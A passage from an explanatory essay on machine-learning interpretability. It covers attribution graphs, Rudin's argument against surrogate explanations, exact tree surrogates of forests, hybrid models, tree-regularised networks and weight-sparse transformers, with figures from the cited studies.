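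Grouping by hand takes a lot of work. A post on the forum LessWrong, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes a way to automate it by testing how features respond to related prompts. On two circuits for recalling capital cities, the resulting graphs had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

Larger transcoders can make the grouping harder. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Enlarging the transcoder improves fidelity, but it also makes features more specific, so the reader has more of them to combine. People can also mislabel features. The researchers at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

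A graph can also be easy to read but leave out what the reader wants to know. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active after "(b)" in the list of options. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step depends on attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

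In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they write that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is the judgement of experts using an interface their own team designed, which they say takes some time to learn to use well. It does not measure how well the graphs would help other people predict what the model will do.

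## When is it reasonable to rely on a surrogate?

The best-known case against relying on surrogates comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It concerns decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit, and has three steps:

1. If a surrogate matched its target perfectly, people could use the surrogate and discard the target.
2. If it does not match perfectly, it is wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where.
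3. People should therefore make high-stakes decisions with models that are readable from the start.

Rudin adds three practical objections. Anyone looking for a fault has to check two models instead of one. A judge who knows something missing from the data cannot tell how far to adjust an opaque score. Long questionnaires make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The last two problems would remain even if the surrogate matched the original model perfectly.

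### Exact trees for random forests

A surrogate can match its target perfectly and still be much simpler. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) turns a random forest into the smallest single decision tree that gives the same answer for every possible input.

A forest's answer can change only at a threshold that one of its trees uses. The thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest gives one answer throughout each box. For every block of neighbouring boxes, the algorithm works out the smallest depth a tree needs. If all the boxes in the block have the same answer, the depth is 0. Otherwise it is

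1 + max(depth for one side, depth for the other side)

for the best way of cutting the block in two. A variant minimises the number of leaves instead.

The forests in the experiments had ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives averages over ten forests per dataset.

| Data | Leaves in forest | Fewest leaves in an exact tree | Time to find it | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
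| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 0.01 s | 13 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 0.1 s | 31 |
| Credit | 47 | 39 | 0.2 s | 16 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 18 s | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 215 | 6 s | 22 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 23 min | 36 |

On three datasets the exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest, and the pulsar tree is small enough to read, so Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" is too strong. The practical conclusion of the first step still holds, because the owner of the pulsar forest could use the tree instead. Even then, the tree would be useful for explaining decisions the forest had already made.

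For breast cancer, a tree needs 890 leaves to match the model exactly. Many of those leaves cover combinations of values that never occur in the data, so Vidal and colleagues also tried removing every split that had training examples on only one side. (They started from the shallowest exact trees, which is why the pulsar tree gained a leaf.) Accuracy on test cases changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, but the trees were no longer guaranteed to match the models. Some of the discarded regions cover impossible cases, such as pregnant men, while others may cover cases that haven't come up yet.

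Exact trees also become harder to compute as the number of features grows. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard. The largest of these datasets had 17 features. A faster version of the algorithm keeps the exact match but produces trees with about 20% more leaves. It took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 features and over 130,000 examples.

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) applies the same standard to boosted ensembles, whose trees each correct the errors of earlier ones. Its algorithm looks for a smaller ensemble that matches the original on a limited set of inputs, then searches all possible inputs for a disagreement. If it finds one, it adds that input to the set and tries again. Many of the trees turned out to be unnecessary, but the remaining ensemble may still be too large to read. Vidal and Ferry describe two methods from 2026 that require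 exact agreement only on plausible inputs, and one of them further limits this to inputs on which the original is confident. This allows smaller ensembles, and users know which inputs the guarantee covers.

### False models with known limits

Surrogates of neural networks are rarely exact, so Rudin's objection to inexact surrogates applies to most of them. If a surrogate agrees with the model it explains 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

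By that standard, people could not trust much of science either. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that scientists rely on idealisations, models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and normal pressure, it gives the volume to within about half a percent. At 31°C and 73 times normal pressure, it gives more than three times the true volume. The law still helps people understand gases, because they know roughly where it fails and because the size and attraction of molecules hardly matter elsewhere.

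A surrogate can work in the same way. The three-leaf loan tree gives the wrong answer for 6% of all applicants, but if a note limits it to "incomes below 90", it makes no errors on the applicants it covers. Its overall error rate is therefore not enough to decide whether people should rely on it.

Physicists know from experiment and theory where the gas law fails, but there is no such guide to where a trained network's surrogate fails. A fidelity score of 94% doesn't show which 6% of cases the two models disagree on. Checking that they agree about the person in question helps, but it is not enough. For example, the tree and the network both approve a loan for an applicant who earns 95 and owes 10, but the tree wrongly implies that a debt of 30 would have led to refusal.

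A surrogate that gives the wrong reasons also cannot be defended as an idealisation. The gas law leaves out minor causes, whereas a surrogate that attributes refusals to late fees when the network uses missed payments replaces the real cause with a false one. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This is sensible because a bank can still learn from a summary how refusals vary with income.

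### A surrogate that has to fit every observation

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to discover a surrogate's failures while it is in use. The method draws on constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must fit everything observed but need not be true of what nobody can observe. Similarly, a surrogate must agree with its target on every input recorded so far. When it fails on a new input, its maintainers revise it by a published procedure and document the change. They promise nothing about untried inputs and do not claim to have found the target's real reasoning.

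A plain list of past inputs and outputs would also fit every observation, so the surrogate must have a form that people can follow. In the demonstration, the target was a small network that sorted abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes from seven measurements. For each animal, LIME picked out up to three features that most influenced the network's answer. Each rule in the surrogate gives a range for every feature in one such set, and an answer. If a new animal fits no rule for its set of features, the algorithm widens a rule or adds one. If it fits a rule with the wrong answer, the algorithm breaks up that rule and reassigns the animals it covered.

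After 4,177 animals the surrogate had 20 rules, and 187 animals (4.5%) had required a revision. The surrogate is guaranteed to fit past cases perfectly, so that fit is less informative than the revision rate, which measures how often the surrogate failed on cases it had not yet seen. If a surrogate needs no revision over 1,000 randomly chosen new inputs, its users can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of such inputs. They would have to restart the count if the kind of input changed or someone retrained the target.

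The 20 rules are less impressive than they look. They use 16 different sets of features, so at least 12 of the sets have only one rule and therefore only one answer. LIME selects the set by explaining the answer the network has just given. For those 12 sets, the choice of features already determines the answer, and the ranges in the rule add nothing. Nobody could use this surrogate to predict the network's answer for a new animal without running the network first. The proposal doesn't depend on LIME, and a version without LIME would test it better.

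### Are readable models accurate enough?

In the third step, Rudin assumes that a readable model can usually predict about as well as an opaque one. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. Readable models also did just as well as opaque ones in a 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO, where entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it.

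Rudin's most striking example is a list of three rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On the Broward County records, these rules had similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which makes them a candidate to replace it. They are not a surrogate for COMPAS, because two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions for the same people. A defendant whom COMPAS has already rated as high risk therefore learns nothing about that rating from the rules.

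Rudin also offers a general reason to expect readable models to exist. Limited data usually permits many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which researchers call the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a plausible theory, and the exact trees lend it some support. Vidal and colleagues had chosen datasets on which forests clearly outperformed single trees grown by a standard method. Yet on the pulsar data, a single tree with about 12 leaves, which the standard method had failed to find, could do exactly as well as the forest.

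Those forests were very small, however. Vidal and Ferry agree that people should prefer readable models where possible, but hold that complex models predict better in many situations. They report that single trees rarely compete on complex tasks, even when a solver finds the best one. For images, Rudin points to a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a blue jay. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from, although a neural network still determines what counts as similar. No readable model comes close to a large language model at writing open-ended text.

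Readable models also take more work to build. Specialists have to decide what "readable" means in their field, and finding the best small model is a hard computational problem, though the algorithm that produced the three rules ran in less than a minute. Rudin replies that the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed decision about someone's freedom or health. She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Even that would be useful, because without the comparison nobody can tell whether the opaque model is more accurate.

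### Using a readable model for most cases

A lender can use different models for different applicants. In the loan example, the three-leaf tree could decide for applicants with incomes below 90 and the network for the rest. The tree would then handle 90% of applicants, and no decisions would change. For those applicants, the tree would no longer be a surrogate, because its rules would be the actual reasons for the decisions.

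Researchers call this a hybrid model. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) adds a readable part to any existing opaque model. It needs only that model's predictions, so it works even if the model is a trade secret. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, 2023) also considers fitting the readable part first and then training an opaque model for the remaining cases. In the experiments, hybrids of rule lists and opaque models predicted as well as an opaque model alone, and sometimes better.

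People whose cases go to the opaque part get no better explanation than before. If the readable part takes the easy cases, these people will often be the ones with the most reason to ask for an explanation.

### Training a network that a tree can imitate

Jacobian matching adjusts a surrogate to suit its target. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, did the opposite and trained the target so that a small tree could imitate it. Their training minimises

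prediction error + λ × average path length

The path length is the number of tests that a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs applies to an input. Fitting a tree does not show how to adjust the network's weights, so the training itself relies on a surrogate, which is a smaller network trained to estimate the path length from those weights.

The researchers tested the method on speech recordings and on the records of patients with sepsis or HIV. In the medical tasks, the tree agreed with the network on 81% to 93% of cases, with the lowest agreement for death in hospital and the highest for tasks including death of HIV patients. When the trees were small, these networks usually predicted better than networks trained with standard penalties on the weights or trees trained without a network. A specialist in sepsis noticed that one tree gave some young patients without organ failure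 a high risk of death, which suggested that the data lacked something important. Training on the speech data took less than 4% longer on average, because the researchers updated the second network only occasionally.

Even so, the trees misrepresented the network in 7% to 19% of the medical cases, so Rudin's second step fully applies to them. Craven and Shavlik's trees had matched ordinary networks about as often, although on simpler tasks. In addition, the doctor reads the tree, even though the better predictions come from the network.

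In a later paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues accept that for some tasks there may be no network that is both accurate and close to a small tree. They propose a separate tree for each group that experts define in advance, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care. A doctor then knows which patients each tree is meant to cover, whereas a LIME explanation does not show which patients it applies to.

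### Networks with few connections

Rudin's advice is hardest to apply to language models, because they have no readable alternative. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

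They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, a second records whether the mark was single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the place where the closing mark belongs. Disabling the few units in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

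The circuit for nested lists passed a more demanding test. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts a failure on new inputs is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a high fidelity score.

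They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role of their own, which is not true of dense models.

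A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the abilities of leading models. They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

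A bridged sparse model is itself a surrogate, and two hand-picked examples are weak evidence that it works the way the dense model does. Its advantage is that researchers could build one for a narrow purpose. Gao and colleagues suggest covering only the behaviour that matters most for safety, such as deception or the refusal of requests, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a leading model can do.
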